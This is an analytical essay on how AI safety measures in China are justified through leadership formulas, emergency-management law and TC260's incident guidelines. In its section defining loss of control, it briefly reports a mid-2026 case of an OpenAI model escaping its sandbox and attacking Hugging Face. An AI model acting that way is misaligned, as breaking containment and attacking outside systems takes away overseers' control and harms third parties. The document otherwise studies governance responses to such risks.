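# How AI safety proposals are framed within China's domestic governance priorities

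## Who makes AI policy in China, and what does "safety" mean there?

People who want China to guard against the worst risks of advanced artificial intelligence usually justify their proposals by goals that the country's leaders have already announced. For example, *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) presents tests for dangerous capabilities as early warning. These tests check whether a model can do something that would enable severe harm, such as guiding an amateur through making a pathogen. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues argue that developers should monitor their models' capabilities for the same reason the China Earthquake Administration monitors seismic activity, which is to raise the alarm in time. Testing then belongs to a phase of emergency management that Chinese law already prescribes for natural disasters and epidemics.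 The same tests could also be presented as protection against human extinction, which researchers at Anthropic, an American developer, have warned about. Their warnings drew attention in China in September 2026, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026).

Framing here means the reasons people give for a measure. These are hard to separate from the measure in practice, because they affect what a good version of it looks like. An official who accepts capability tests as early warning will want developers to repeat them periodically and send the results to someone who can act on them. One who accepted the tests as protection against extinction might first ask whether anyone should build the model.

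The reason given for safety work can also affect which tests people propose. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, an account of the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July, Alvin Graylin judged that proposals about AI escaping human control were unlikely to gain traction with Chinese authorities. He thought proposals for joint work against people who would misuse AI in cyber, biological or chemical attacks had better prospects. Anyone following that judgment would propose tests of weapons knowledge first and leave tests of whether AI can copy itself for later. Graylin's judgment rests largely on conversations with unnamed contacts, and it may have become outdated quickly. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that by September China's AI regulator was itself flagging loss-of-control risks.

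Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, such as Anthropic's Fable 5 in July 2026. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download, modify and run. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released one that same month, Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it had overtaken Fable 5 on a widely watched coding leaderboard, according to The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open?* (2026). A frontier model can therefore also be open-weight, in which case its developer cannot recall the copies that other people have downloaded.

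Catastrophic risk is the risk of harm on the scale of a major natural disaster or worse. Zhang and colleagues set the threshold at dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage, which they describe as consistent with the top tier of China's disaster relief plan. One example would be terrorists using a model to learn how to build a biological weapon. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably direct, correct or shut down an AI system. Paul Triolo, in the same collection as Graylin, recounts a limited case from mid-2026, when an OpenAI model escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it, and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

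### The institutions

The Communist Party sets the direction of policy and the government carries it out. Xi Jinping heads the Politburo, the Party's leading body, and its seven-member Standing Committee. At a Politburo study session in April 2025, he called for systems of "technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response" for AI. Many later safety proposals draw on this phrase. The State Council, the cabinet under Premier Li Qiang, issues plans and supervises the ministries.

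According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, Xi has spread responsibility for AI among several senior leaders. Cai Qi, his chief of staff, sits on the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Party body above the internet regulator, and warnings about AI are likely to reach the top quickly through him. Ding Xuexiang, the executive vice premier, oversees economic planning and the science and technology agenda, so different leaders below Xi represent development and risk.

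China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which sits under that commission and was already responsible for controlling information before it took on AI. It has authority over online content, data and algorithms, and it runs registration, the procedure by which it assesses and records a public-facing generative AI service before launch. The China Media Project, a research group that studies the Party's language and media, instead places the CAC directly under the Party's Propaganda Department. Overlapping personnel explain much of the discrepancy, since Zhuang Rongwen, who has led the CAC since 2018, also directs the commission's general office and is a deputy head of the Propaganda Department.

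Two technical bodies work under the CAC's guidance. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes most AI safety standards. CNCERT, the national computer emergency response team, issues public alerts. In March 2026 it warned that OpenClaw, a popular open-source AI agent, might misunderstand an instruction and delete a user's emails or core production data. The two bodies jointly publish the AI Safety Governance Framework, China's main official catalogue of AI risks. Research laboratories, universities and companies such as Alibaba and Huawei also contributed to the framework's second version, according to its acknowledgments (Sheehan and Singer, 2025, *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*).

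The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) handles industrial policy and technical standards for industry, so it must consider the growth of AI companies as well as their faults. Its responsibilities overlap with the CAC's. For example, the ministry issued a warning about OpenClaw through its vulnerability database a month before CNCERT did. The ministry's think tank, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), studies policy and tests models. In a November 2025 report, CAICT evaluated fifteen code-writing models from the Zhipu, DeepSeek and Qwen families and rated two of them high risk. One of its concerns was how often a non-professional could get complete attack code from the models.

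The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, views AI in terms of espionage and threats to the state. In September 2026, its minister, Chen Yixin, called for quickly creating a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks (China Daily, *Minister calls for AI risk control system*, 2026).

Much of the expertise on frontier risks is outside the ministries. The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory trains its own large models and maintains OpenCompass, a platform that runs hundreds of benchmarks on other developers' models. Leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) around the Paris AI summit in early 2025 and presented it as China's counterpart to foreign AI safety institutes, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025). CnAISDA is a network with no testing staff of its own, but some of its members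 test models. Its members include the Shanghai laboratory, CAICT and an institute at Tsinghua University.

Concordia AI, a Beijing social enterprise, works on AI safety and connects Chinese and foreign specialists. In July 2025, it and the Shanghai laboratory wrote a framework for managing frontier risks. Concordia also publishes much of the English-language reporting on Chinese AI safety, so that reporting often comes from a participant in the work it covers.

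No institution on this list has both expertise in frontier models and the power to block their release. Asia Society calls this an "expertise-authority gap" and finds a similar one in Washington. The Shanghai laboratory comes closest in technical expertise, but Triolo saw little public evidence that it can demand a competitor's model before release or that its findings count in the CAC's approvals. He doesn't think this fragmentation of expertise and authority is accidental, because Beijing has also governed semiconductors and biotechnology through overlapping institutions. The fragmentation leaves specialists in frontier risk dependent on officials with other priorities, so they have to make their case in terms those officials can use.

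### What binds and what does not

In the 2024 talk *AI Policy in China*, Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI sorted the country's AI policy into layers, from top leadership directives through binding regulations down to voluntary standards. The table is based on these layers and adds plans and guidance.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Example | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech or Party decision | Xi; the Party's Central Committee | Resolution of July 2024 calling for oversight systems for AI safety | Not law, but officials must act on it |
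| Plan | State Council, sometimes with the Central Committee | National Emergency Response Plan, February 2025 | Directs the bureaucracy |
| Law | National People's Congress or its Standing Committee | Cybersecurity Law, revised October 2025 | Binds companies and agencies |
| Departmental rule | The CAC, often with other ministries | Interim Measures on generative AI services, August 2023 | Binds providers of public services |
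| Recommended standard | TC260 drafts it | GB/T 45654-2025 on security requirements for generative AI | Voluntary in form |
| Guidance | TC260 and CNCERT | AI Safety Governance Framework, 2024, with later versions in 2025 and 2026 | Does not bind |

A rule's formal rank is a poor guide to what a company has to do. The revised Cybersecurity Law ranks near the top, but Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #23* found no new legal requirement in its added clause on AI. The "T" in GB/T marks a standard as recommended, but developers in practice treat the standard as a requirement, because a company cannot lawfully launch a public chatbot until it has registered with the CAC, and the standard sets out what the assessment covers. A general AI law might bring formal rank and practice closer together. The National People's Congress put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, though Legal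 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that no official draft had appeared.

Guidance can also develop into stronger measures, sometimes quickly. TC260 published the first Framework in September 2024 and had a draft list of the standards needed to carry it out by January 2025. Ten days after the second version appeared, the committee was inviting organisations to help write a formal standard for grading AI risks. Sheehan and Singer expect China to convert guidance in this way much faster than the United States does with comparable documents. Local policies can also become national ones, because Beijing often lets provinces try a policy before adopting it nationally. Ng's team found six provincial-level governments with policies on large models or artificial general intelligence, and most of these policies were mainly meant to promote development.

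### How a leader's phrase travels

An official formula (*tifa*, 提法) is a fixed phrase from a leader's speech or a Party document that lower bodies repeat and use to justify their own measures. Wang (2025), in *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party*, a study for the research organisation RAND, identifies four features of a *tifa*. It expresses a political judgment, and Party media repeat it word for word. A clear line of authority connects it to a leader or leading institution. It appears in documents circulated to Party organs. It often settles a conflict between two goals by declaring that the Party will pursue both, as in the "integrated approach to development and security".

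Leaders argue in internal channels over the wording of official phrases, and publish the phrases once there is at least the appearance of consensus. Officials then show loyalty by repeating them verbatim, a practice called *biaotai* (表态). China Media Project's *Watchwords* (2012) treats these phrases, which read like filler to an outsider, as deliberate political signals in which even a small change of wording can reflect a shift of power.

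Technical standards can also be traced to named initiatives from the national leadership. In October 2023 Beijing announced its Global AI Governance Initiative, a statement of principles for the world. Eleven months later TC260 published its *AI Safety Governance Framework Version 1.0* (2024), whose stated purpose was to implement that initiative. The committee then based its draft list of standards on the Framework.

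A proposal benefits greatly from a place in such a chain. Officials who adopt it can report that they are carrying out an instruction, which is safer than presenting it as their own idea. It is also harder to oppose, because critics must explain why it is the wrong way to do what the leader asked. And it avoids a danger Wang describes, that leaders may see a popular slogan with no source in their own decisions as a challenge to their authority. A phrase such as "existential risk", imported from English-language debate, starts at a disadvantage for that reason, though a leader can always give it the authority it lacks. Xi did something like this at the Shanghai conference in July 2026, when he called for measures "to forestall loss of control". The translation comes from *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo by MIRI, an American research institute concerned with extreme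 AI risks.

One weakness of this method is that the formulas are broad. "Early risk warning" could equally describe an alert about online rumours or a test of whether an AI model will help with bioweapons. Officials also repeat formulas partly to show loyalty, so an agency's use of one is weak evidence of what it will do.

### *Anquan*

The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) covers both safety (freedom from accidents) and security (protection from enemies and disorder). Translators have to pick one or print both. The newsletter ChinAI translated the title of a CAICT study as "AI Safety/Security Governance Research Report". In December 2024, seventeen Chinese AI companies signed a pledge whose Chinese title uses the single word *anquan*, while the English text uses "AI safety and security".

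In Chinese AI policy, "safety" most often means content security, or ensuring that a model's output contains nothing illegal or politically forbidden. The standard GB/T 45654-2025 names 31 risks, and the China Media Project notes that violations of "core socialist values" come first. Sheehan and Singer also identify control of political content as the main reason for China's binding AI rules so far.

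*Anquan* can also mean cybersecurity, the protection of systems and data against theft, tampering and attack. This is the main field of TC260 and CNCERT, and it now includes attacks carried out with the help of AI. A third meaning is the safety of the model itself, or whether it behaves as its developers and users intend. Failures of this kind range from everyday hallucinations, the false statements that models present as fact, to the extreme case of loss of control. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led benchmark that targets hallucinations, among other problems.

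Some dangers fit under more than one of these headings. Instructions for making a nerve agent are illegal content and also evidence of what the model can do. Someone who wants developers to test for such knowledge can therefore ask the CAC to extend a check it already runs, instead of having to persuade it to take on a new kind of risk. But because *anquan* is a loose term, an agency can also respond to a call for more of it by tightening censorship.

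Graylin's contacts close to the regulators told him that "safety" in practice meant security and information control. At the same conference, Triolo agreed that *anquan* had more often referred to public safety and social stability, but thought the usage was beginning to change. Analysts disagree about how seriously officials take the extreme risks. The word *anquan* can cover all of these concerns. After the second Framework came out in September 2025, Wang Yingchun of the Shanghai AI Laboratory wrote in a commentary on the CAC's website that its purpose was to guard national security, social stability and the long-term survival of humanity, in that order, according to China Daily's summary.

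## Which stated goals of the leadership can AI safety measures appeal to?

Of the leadership's stated goals, safety proposals most readily cite Xi Jinping's April 2025 call for monitoring, warning and response. Parts of this formula predate his call, and Xi has added to it since. The table gives the wording of the main texts in English translation.

| Date | Occasion or document | Wording on risk |
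|---|---|---|
| 31 October 2018 | Politburo session on AI | "analysis and prevention of potential risks" |
| 30 May 2023 | National Security Commission | "risk monitoring and early warning system", for national security in general |
| July 2024 | Third Plenum resolution | "institute oversight systems to ensure AI safety" |
| 25 April 2025 | Politburo session on AI | "technology monitoring, early warning for risks, and emergency response" |
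| May 2025 | White paper on national security | "agile governance, tiered management" |
| 30 January 2026 | Politburo session on future industries | The April 2025 formula, plus "technology out of control" |
| March 2026 | 15th Five-Year Plan | "safety monitoring, risk early warning, and emergency response" |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech at the World AI Conference | The formula, plus "always under human control" and "forestall loss of control" |

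### From potential risks to emergency response

The Politburo held its first study session on AI in October 2018. At these sessions, which last about two hours, an expert usually lectures the Party's top leaders and Xi then speaks. The official report, translated by Stanford's DigiChina project as *Xi Jinping Calls for ‘Healthy Development’ of AI* (2018), has one sentence on risk, in a long passage about using AI in schools, health care and policing. Xi asked officials to analyse and prevent potential risks and to keep AI "secure, reliable, and controllable", but he described no system for doing so.

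In May 2023 the National Security Commission, a Party body under Xi, adopted guidelines on building a monitoring and early warning system for national security risks. It also wanted better security governance of AI, but China's State Council lists this as a separate item, so the meeting does not amount to a call for early warning about AI. According to Beijing Review, the commission also told officials to prepare for "worst-case and extreme-case scenarios", but this did not refer to AI in particular.

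The Party's Central Committee addressed AI safety directly at its Third Plenum in July 2024. In the plenum's resolution, it called for oversight systems, as Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI note in *Xi's Message to the Politburo on AI*, DigiChina's collection of expert comments on the April 2025 Politburo session. The clause did not specify what the oversight would consist of. By spring 2025, an anonymous contributor to the newsletter ChinaTalk could see no substantive result from it except the founding of CnAISDA, the network of Chinese safety institutions.

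Xi was more specific in April 2025, when he wanted laws, policies and ethical criteria for AI, and systems for monitoring, warning and response, according to Xinhua's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). The Chinese text, which CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025) prints beside an English version, calls these systems 技术监测、风险预警、应急响应体系. The first term, 技术监测, can mean monitoring a technology, which would include testing what a new model can do, or monitoring by technical means, which would include using software to scan for harmful output.

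Wagner and Zhou pointed out that the full phrase was new, and that Chinese leaders had never called AI risks "unprecedented". The summary also gave safety a full paragraph, while such summaries usually give it a sentence or two. But Xi named no specific danger. In the same collection, Helen Toner of Georgetown University noted that the summary mentions neither large language models nor general-purpose AI. People who propose frontier safety measures can therefore specify the danger themselves.

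The following month the government published a white paper on national security. Its phrase "agile governance, tiered management" repeats language from the Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. Agile governance means revising rules quickly as the technology changes, and tiered management means stricter rules for riskier systems. Unlike the April formula, tiered management gives safety advocates a reason to argue that the most capable models should be treated differently from an ordinary chatbot.

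### How loss of control entered

In January 2026 the Politburo studied "future industries", which include quantum technology, nuclear fusion, brain–computer interfaces and robots with AI. The lecturer was Yu Xiaohui of CAICT, the industry ministry's think tank. In the summary released the next day, available as CSIS's *At the 24th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2026), Xi asked officials only to "guard against related risks". The summary does not indicate that he repeated the formula.

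The Party journal *Qiushi* then printed the speech in its 1 June issue, which CGTN (2026) announced the day before. This version has much more on risk. In *前瞻布局和发展未来产业* ("Forward-looking planning and development of future industries"), Xi (2026) repeated the April 2025 formula verbatim. He told officials to deal in advance with new kinds of risk, such as technology getting out of control (技术失控), the breakdown of ethical norms and the misuse of data.

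The January speech therefore extended the formula from AI to other emerging technologies and added loss of control to it. The April 2025 speech is public only as a summary, and the January text shows how much a summary can leave out, so Xi may have said more in April about the dangers of AI than outsiders know. The Party may also have edited the January text in the four months before it appeared, so it may differ from what Xi said.

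Between these two publications, in March 2026, the National People's Congress approved the 15th Five-Year Plan, which sets priorities for 2026 to 2030. The plan repeats the formula, changing only "technology" monitoring to "safety" monitoring, and places it within risk management over the whole life of an AI system. The formula seems to have been added late. The government based the plan on the Party's proposal of October 2025. In the translation in Geopolitechs' *China's plan for the next five years (2026–2030)*, the proposal's corresponding sentence on AI governance calls for laws, policies, application norms and ethical guidelines, but not for monitoring or emergency response.

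A place in the plan matters because five-year plans influence budgets, regulatory agendas and the incentives of officials. The previous plan referred only briefly to innovation in AI safety technology. However, the new plan's only examples of AI risks are data abuse, deepfakes and privacy breaches, as AI Safety in China's *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026) observed. The plan's general wording helps an official seeking a mandate to test models for weapons knowledge, but its examples help less. At the same annual meetings, Miao Wei, a former industry minister, took the emergency component literally and proposed an emergency mechanism for AI that would involve several departments and regular drills.

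Xi's tone became more worried that summer. *Xi Jinping grows wary of AI risks* (Trivium China, 2026) reports that on 8 July he told the country's scientists that AI was an "increasingly apparent double-edged sword". Nine days later he opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai with a speech published in official English translation as *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi, 2026). In the second of its four main points, on security, he repeated the formula and said its purposes were to strengthen "the line of security", prevent abuse and malicious use, and keep AI "always under human control". Near the end he called for constantly refining measures "to forestall loss of control".

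The stated purpose was vaguer in April 2025, when the systems were meant to make AI safe, reliable and controllable. "Controllable" has several meanings in Chinese policy. In the same April summary, Xi also wanted chips and basic software to be "autonomously controllable", which DigiChina's editor explains as free of troublesome dependence on foreigners. Replacing American chips with Chinese ones could serve that goal, but it would do less to achieve "human control".

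Before Xi's July speech, the Global AI Governance Initiative had asked developers to keep AI under human control, and the industry minister, Li Lecheng, had made a similar demand in March 2026. Xi added a link between this aim and the three systems. In DigiChina's *Xi Jinping Headlines World AI Conference*, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies identified the speech as his first known reference to loss of control of AI specifically.

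Xi also asked his audience to take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" (内生和衍生风险) of AI. Inherent risks come from the technology itself, such as a model behaving unpredictably. Secondary risks spread from its use to society or humanity. The AI Safety Governance Framework, the catalogue by TC260 and CNCERT, had used both terms as categories since September 2025. The terms therefore appeared in a technical document before a leader's speech, which reverses the usual order. Xi did not name the Framework's remaining category, risks from how people apply AI, but abuse and malicious use would belong to it.

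These additions don't all have the same standing yet. China's Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026), a long summary of the speech, includes the formula, the inherent and secondary risks, and human control, but omits the sentence about forestalling loss of control. The ministry may have cut that sentence only for length, since it comes in Xi's closing remarks. Still, an official who wants a safe phrase to repeat has better authority for "always under human control" than for "loss of control".

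### Did scientists supply the wording?

Seven months before the April 2025 session, Chinese and foreign scientists met in Venice for the third International Dialogue on AI Safety. Participants included Andrew Yao and Xue Lan from Tsinghua University and computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, according to the organisers' account, *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024). In a statement published in Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, they warned that loss of human control over AI or its malicious use could be catastrophic for all of humanity.

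IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) makes three proposals. The first is for states to agree on emergency preparations for advanced AI through an international body, which would ensure that each country adopts a minimum set of measures. These include model registration and "tripwires", which are agreed signs of danger that would trigger action. The other two proposals are for developers to demonstrate that their systems are safe, and for independent research on how to verify such claims.

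Another possible source of Xi's phrase is closer in time and wording. When CnAISDA introduced itself at the Paris AI summit in February 2025, its papers included the aim of setting "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might pose catastrophic or existential risks. ChinaTalk's contributor thought the phrase Xi used two months later resembled this more closely than it did earlier policy documents, and concluded that Yao and Xue's ideas were resonating with the Party's top leaders. Xue could plausibly have conveyed these ideas to them, since he has lectured at three Politburo study sessions, most recently in 2019 on emergency management.

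The order of events is compatible with influence, but also with several other explanations. Warning and response are ordinary terms in Chinese government. Wagner and Zhou found similar mechanisms in 2021 AI ethics guidelines and in the National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025. The Politburo's session after the one on future industries dealt with natural disasters. According to the summary, which CSIS also translated, Xi asked there for stronger monitoring and early warning and better emergency plans. Xi's staff and the scientists could have independently taken these terms from emergency management.

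The timing of the Paris papers is also hard to interpret. Study sessions take a long time to prepare, and one lecturer from 2013 needed more than three months. If work on the April session began in January 2025, as ChinaTalk's contributor thought possible, it started before the Paris summit. CnAISDA's members might equally have chosen language they already expected the leadership to favour. Only drafts of the speech or the recollections of people who worked on it could settle this, and none are public.

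A phrase can also change meaning when leaders adopt it. Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment, in the DigiChina collection on the April session, argued that Xi had borrowed "global public good" directly from statements such as the one from Venice. But the scientists had called AI *safety* a public good, because every country gains when someone reduces a risk that crosses borders. Xi applied the phrase to AI itself, and used the word for "international" (国际) instead of "global" (全球). ChinaTalk's contributor took him to mean mainly the spread of useful, often Chinese, technology to other countries.

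The July 2026 speech resembles the Venice statement more than the April 2025 summary does, because it mentions malicious use and human control together. That pairing was common by then, and also appears in the Bletchley Declaration, which China signed with other governments in November 2023. The words most likely came from emergency management, and the scientists may have helped persuade leaders to apply them to AI, though the evidence that they did is circumstantial.

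### The goals beside it

Xi has always presented the formula as serving other goals. In the January 2026 speech, the sentence containing it begins with coordinating development and security and ends with creating a good environment for innovation and industry. The Party has called high-quality development its "first task" since 2022. The title of the April 2025 summary mentions self-reliance and practical applications, and its paragraph on risk comes after those on chips, data, industry and talent.

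A safety measure therefore has a better chance if companies can keep releasing products while they carry it out. Capability tests and incident reports meet this condition. A halt to training above some level of capability would not, and the formula offers little support for it. The newer language about loss of control might support a halt if officials came to believe that no safeguard could keep a particular system under human control.

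The leadership's emphasis on development has varied. Singer and Sheehan (2025), in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads*, describe a cycle since 2017 in which the balance between growth and control shifts with the leadership's view of China's technological and economic position. In an analysis of CnAISDA, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) judged that innovation for growth was the immediate priority. A year later, Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group thought safety had gained weight because Chinese models were approaching the frontier. On this view, officials could treat the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged. Support for safety could weaken again if the economy worsened or the technological gap widened.

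Much of the funding and urgency around AI comes from the goal of technological self-reliance. In January 2026 Xi called for "extraordinary measures" to solve "chokepoint" problems, meaning dependence on key technologies that other countries can withhold (*Forward-Looking Planning and Development of Future Industries*, Xi 2026, in translation). Paul Triolo, writing on the April session, thought the leadership probably saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat. Given that fear, rules that slow Chinese developers while American ones carry on would be hard to defend. Funding for Chinese testing tools and safety research is easier to justify because it also builds domestic expertise.

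Open source is harder to reconcile with the formula. Xi's first point in Shanghai was that countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage it, and Premier Li Qiang had promised support for open-source communities in March. Emergency response requires someone to withdraw or repair a dangerous system, but nobody can do this for downloaded copies of an open-weight model, so most monitoring has to happen before release. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China expected the July speech to lead to more capability testing at that stage and stricter rules on what companies may release. She also saw open models as an opportunity for China to make other countries dependent on its technology, which gives officials a reason to keep such rules narrow.

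Social stability is the easiest of these goals to combine with monitoring and warning, but it may also shift their focus away from frontier risks. At its 2023 meeting, the National Security Commission listed political security before AI among its tasks. The Five-Year Plan mentions employment several times and calls for officials to monitor AI's effects on the labour market. An agency could follow Xi's instruction by building systems to track job losses and deepfakes, without ever testing a model for dangerous capabilities.

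## How does China's emergency system work, and where does AI fit in it?

Monitoring, warning and response were routine duties for Chinese officials long before Xi applied the words to AI. The government built the present system, known as "One Plan, Three Systems" (一案三制), after the SARS epidemic of 2003, which officials had at first concealed. The "plan" is a hierarchy of written emergency plans, from a national one down to those of individual factories, and the three systems are the command structure, the operating procedures and the laws. Zhang and colleagues value this system because it already assigns responsibilities and lets officials mobilise resources quickly.

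The State Council issued the first overall emergency plan in 2005, and the national legislature passed the Emergency Response Law in 2007. The legislature revised the law in June 2024, and a new overall plan followed in February 2025, the first in almost 20 years. The Party's Central Committee issued the new plan jointly with the State Council, which a Peking University newsletter on city governance noted as a sign of the plan's high rank.

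The Emergency Response Law defines an emergency as a sudden event that causes or may cause serious harm to society and requires emergency measures. It recognises four classes: natural disasters, accidents, public health incidents and "social security" incidents such as terrorism and riots. Officials grade the first three from Level 1, the most severe, to Level 4, and grade the fourth under separate rules.

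### The four phases

The law has a chapter for each phase of emergency management. The table gives the main duties.

| Phase | Governments | Organisations and individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Write plans, register hazards, train officials, store supplies | Every organisation looks for hazards regularly, removes them and reports them |
| Monitoring and early warning | Run monitoring networks, assess the signs, issue warnings | Anyone who notices signs of an emergency reports them at once |
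| Response and rescue | Rescue people, control the source of danger, close sites, halt risky production | The affected organisation contains the danger and reports to the county government; individuals follow orders |
| Recovery and reconstruction | End the emergency measures, assess losses, rebuild, investigate causes | Those responsible for harm pay compensation |

Warnings have four colour-coded levels, from blue (the lowest) to red. At the two lower levels, local governments activate their plans, collect more information and have experts forecast what will happen. At the two higher levels, they can also put rescue teams on standby, evacuate people and close dangerous places. The law forbids officials to delay, falsify or suppress reports, as some did during the SARS outbreak.

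Some industries have stricter duties. Mines, builders and companies that handle explosives, dangerous chemicals or radioactive material must write their own emergency plans and keep rescue equipment. AI developers are not on this list, but they are covered by the general duty to look for hazards, which applies to "all units" (所有单位). An organisation whose failure to take precautions leads to an emergency of Level 3 or above can lose its licence and be fined up to one million yuan (about $140,000). Losing its licence would be the more serious penalty for a large AI company, which could easily absorb the fine.

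Earthquakes show how the phases work together. In December 2025, for example, Inner Mongolia's government issued a new earthquake emergency plan that applies the national law and the national earthquake plan to the region. Before any earthquake, officials survey dangerous areas and prepare shelters, and schools hold drills. Seismic stations monitor for earthquakes. When a fault ruptures, the nearest stations detect fast, weak waves, and a warning can reach more distant towns seconds before the slower, destructive waves arrive. Broadcasters and telephone operators must pass on official warnings promptly and free of charge. After the earthquake, governments at every level must immediately begin the tasks the plan assigns them, with saving lives first. Once the danger has passed, they assess the damage and rebuild.

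An earthquake warning of a few seconds is useful only because seismologists know what the signal means and people know what to do when they hear it. For a warning about an AI model to be useful, someone would likewise have to decide in advance which test results were alarming and who should do what in response.

### What the 2025 plan says about AI

AI first entered this system as a tool. The revised law mentions it once, in an article that encourages officials to use the internet, cloud computing and AI in emergencies. The Peking University newsletter, published two months after the new plan, was also about how AI could help carry it out. The Ministry of Emergency Management has its own model, Jiu'an, which one of its directors called the "intelligent brain" of the national command headquarters, according to *China's emergency management authorities step up use of AI model* (Jiang, 2025).

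The overall plan of February 2025 also treats AI as a possible source of emergencies. Under its section on monitoring, local governments and ministries must improve their networks and strengthen "comprehensive monitoring" of 22 things. These include weather, water, earthquakes, forests, objects in space, critical infrastructure, traffic, infectious disease, plant pests, food and drug safety, and unusual financial movements. The last two items on the list are network data security and "artificial intelligence security" (人工智能安全).

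The passage requires officials to gather and share information about AI security, spot early signs of an emergency, and propose warnings and countermeasures. It gives companies no new duties, and it doesn't specify what officials should measure or which result would justify a warning.

Zhang and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the list. They write that it places AI security beside earthquakes and infectious diseases among areas that require "mass monitoring and prevention", and that this indicates the authorities are seriously considering catastrophic AI risks. But the phrase they quote (群测群防) describes a method of monitoring, not the gravity of a threat. It means having ordinary people watch for danger, as villagers do for landslides, and under the plan officials are to combine this with specialist monitoring across the whole list.

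The other items on the list also don't show how severe the drafters expected an AI emergency to be. They include earthquakes and epidemics, which suggest mass death, as well as plant pests and traffic, which suggest ordinary administration. Every item could lead to an emergency, and emergencies range from Level 4 to Level 1. AI's inclusion therefore shows only that the drafters thought it could cause a sudden event requiring a government response.

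Other parts of the plan somewhat support Zhang and colleagues' case. The plan applies directly to the central leadership's handling of Level 1 emergencies and only guides the handling of smaller ones. It tells officials to prepare for extremes and to raise the response level decisively for events that are unlikely, high-risk and unusual. An AI catastrophe would fit that description well. But these instructions cover all hazards, and the drafters did not connect them to AI.

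The plan also has no category for AI emergencies. It lists cybersecurity, data security and information security incidents under accidents, and the Party's cyberspace office (the same body as the CAC) coordinates the response to them. That office would probably coordinate the response to most AI incidents too. But the plan assigns leadership by the kind of harm, whatever the cause. If terrorists used a model to make a pathogen, the National Health Commission would lead the medical response and the Ministry of Public Security would deal with the attack. The CAC, which had registered the model, would have no obvious role until someone discovered that AI was involved.

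A dedicated emergency plan for AI would be better evidence of serious concern than AI security's place in the February 2025 list, because officials would have to specify the events they feared. China has such plans for other digital risks, but not for AI. The industry ministry's plan for data security incidents, for example, defines the incident, sets out four levels and names the group inside the ministry that takes command.

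### TC260's emergency guidelines

The most detailed official instructions on AI emergencies come from TC260, the cybersecurity standards committee. It published draft guidelines for generative AI services on 18 December 2024 and gave the public two weeks to comment, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on TC260 guide on generated artificial intelligence service security emergency* (2024). The final version appeared on 22 September 2025.

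The draft was therefore public four months before Xi called for emergency response systems for AI, and two months before the new national plan. Concordia AI sees the guidelines as part of an effort to adapt emergency management to AI "as President Xi called for in April". His speech may have raised their priority or helped TC260 finish them, but it cannot be why the committee started work on them.

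The guidelines belong to TC260's series of "practice guides". In another guide in the series, drafted in January 2026, the committee describes practice guides as technical documents that publicise standards and offer guidance on using them, so they aren't directly binding. However, the guidelines are meant to help companies comply with the 2023 rules on generative AI, which are binding. They address both AI service providers and the government departments that respond to incidents.

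TC260 sorts incidents into ten categories, which it took from GB/T 20986-2023, the general Chinese standard for classifying cybersecurity incidents, as LexisNexis' *TC260 Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standard* (2025) explains. That standard covers malware, network attacks, data security, information content, equipment failure, improper operation, security weaknesses, abnormal behaviour, force majeure and "other". Three of these receive most of the attention in the AI guidelines:

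- Content security incidents involve harmful or illegal output. An example is a chatbot that shares hacking techniques.
- Data security incidents include leaks, tampering, and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants false or malicious material in the data a model learns from.
- Cyberattacks include tampering with the model itself and flooding a service with requests until it fails.

An incident's severity depends on the importance of the affected services and data, the seriousness of business losses, and the level of social harm, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). Severity has four levels, as in the Emergency Response Law. Concordia AI gives large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security as an example of Level 1, and a mass leak of sensitive personal data as an example of Level 2.

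The duties follow four phases that resemble those in the law:

- In preparation, a provider writes response plans for each type and level of incident, appoints a response team, and holds training and drills. It also maintains lists of forbidden keywords and a library of test questions.
- In monitoring and early warning, it watches the model's inputs, outputs and parameters and the traffic on its systems, with automatic alerts.
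- In the response phase, it grades the incident, activates the right plan, investigates, and contains the problem, if necessary by suspending the service or retraining the model. It then restores and tests the service. It must report incidents of Level 3 and above immediately, and can report lesser ones through routine channels, as Digital Policy Alert's *National Cybersecurity Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guide on generated AI service security* (2025) notes.
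- In review and improvement, it audits what happened and updates its plans, manuals and training.

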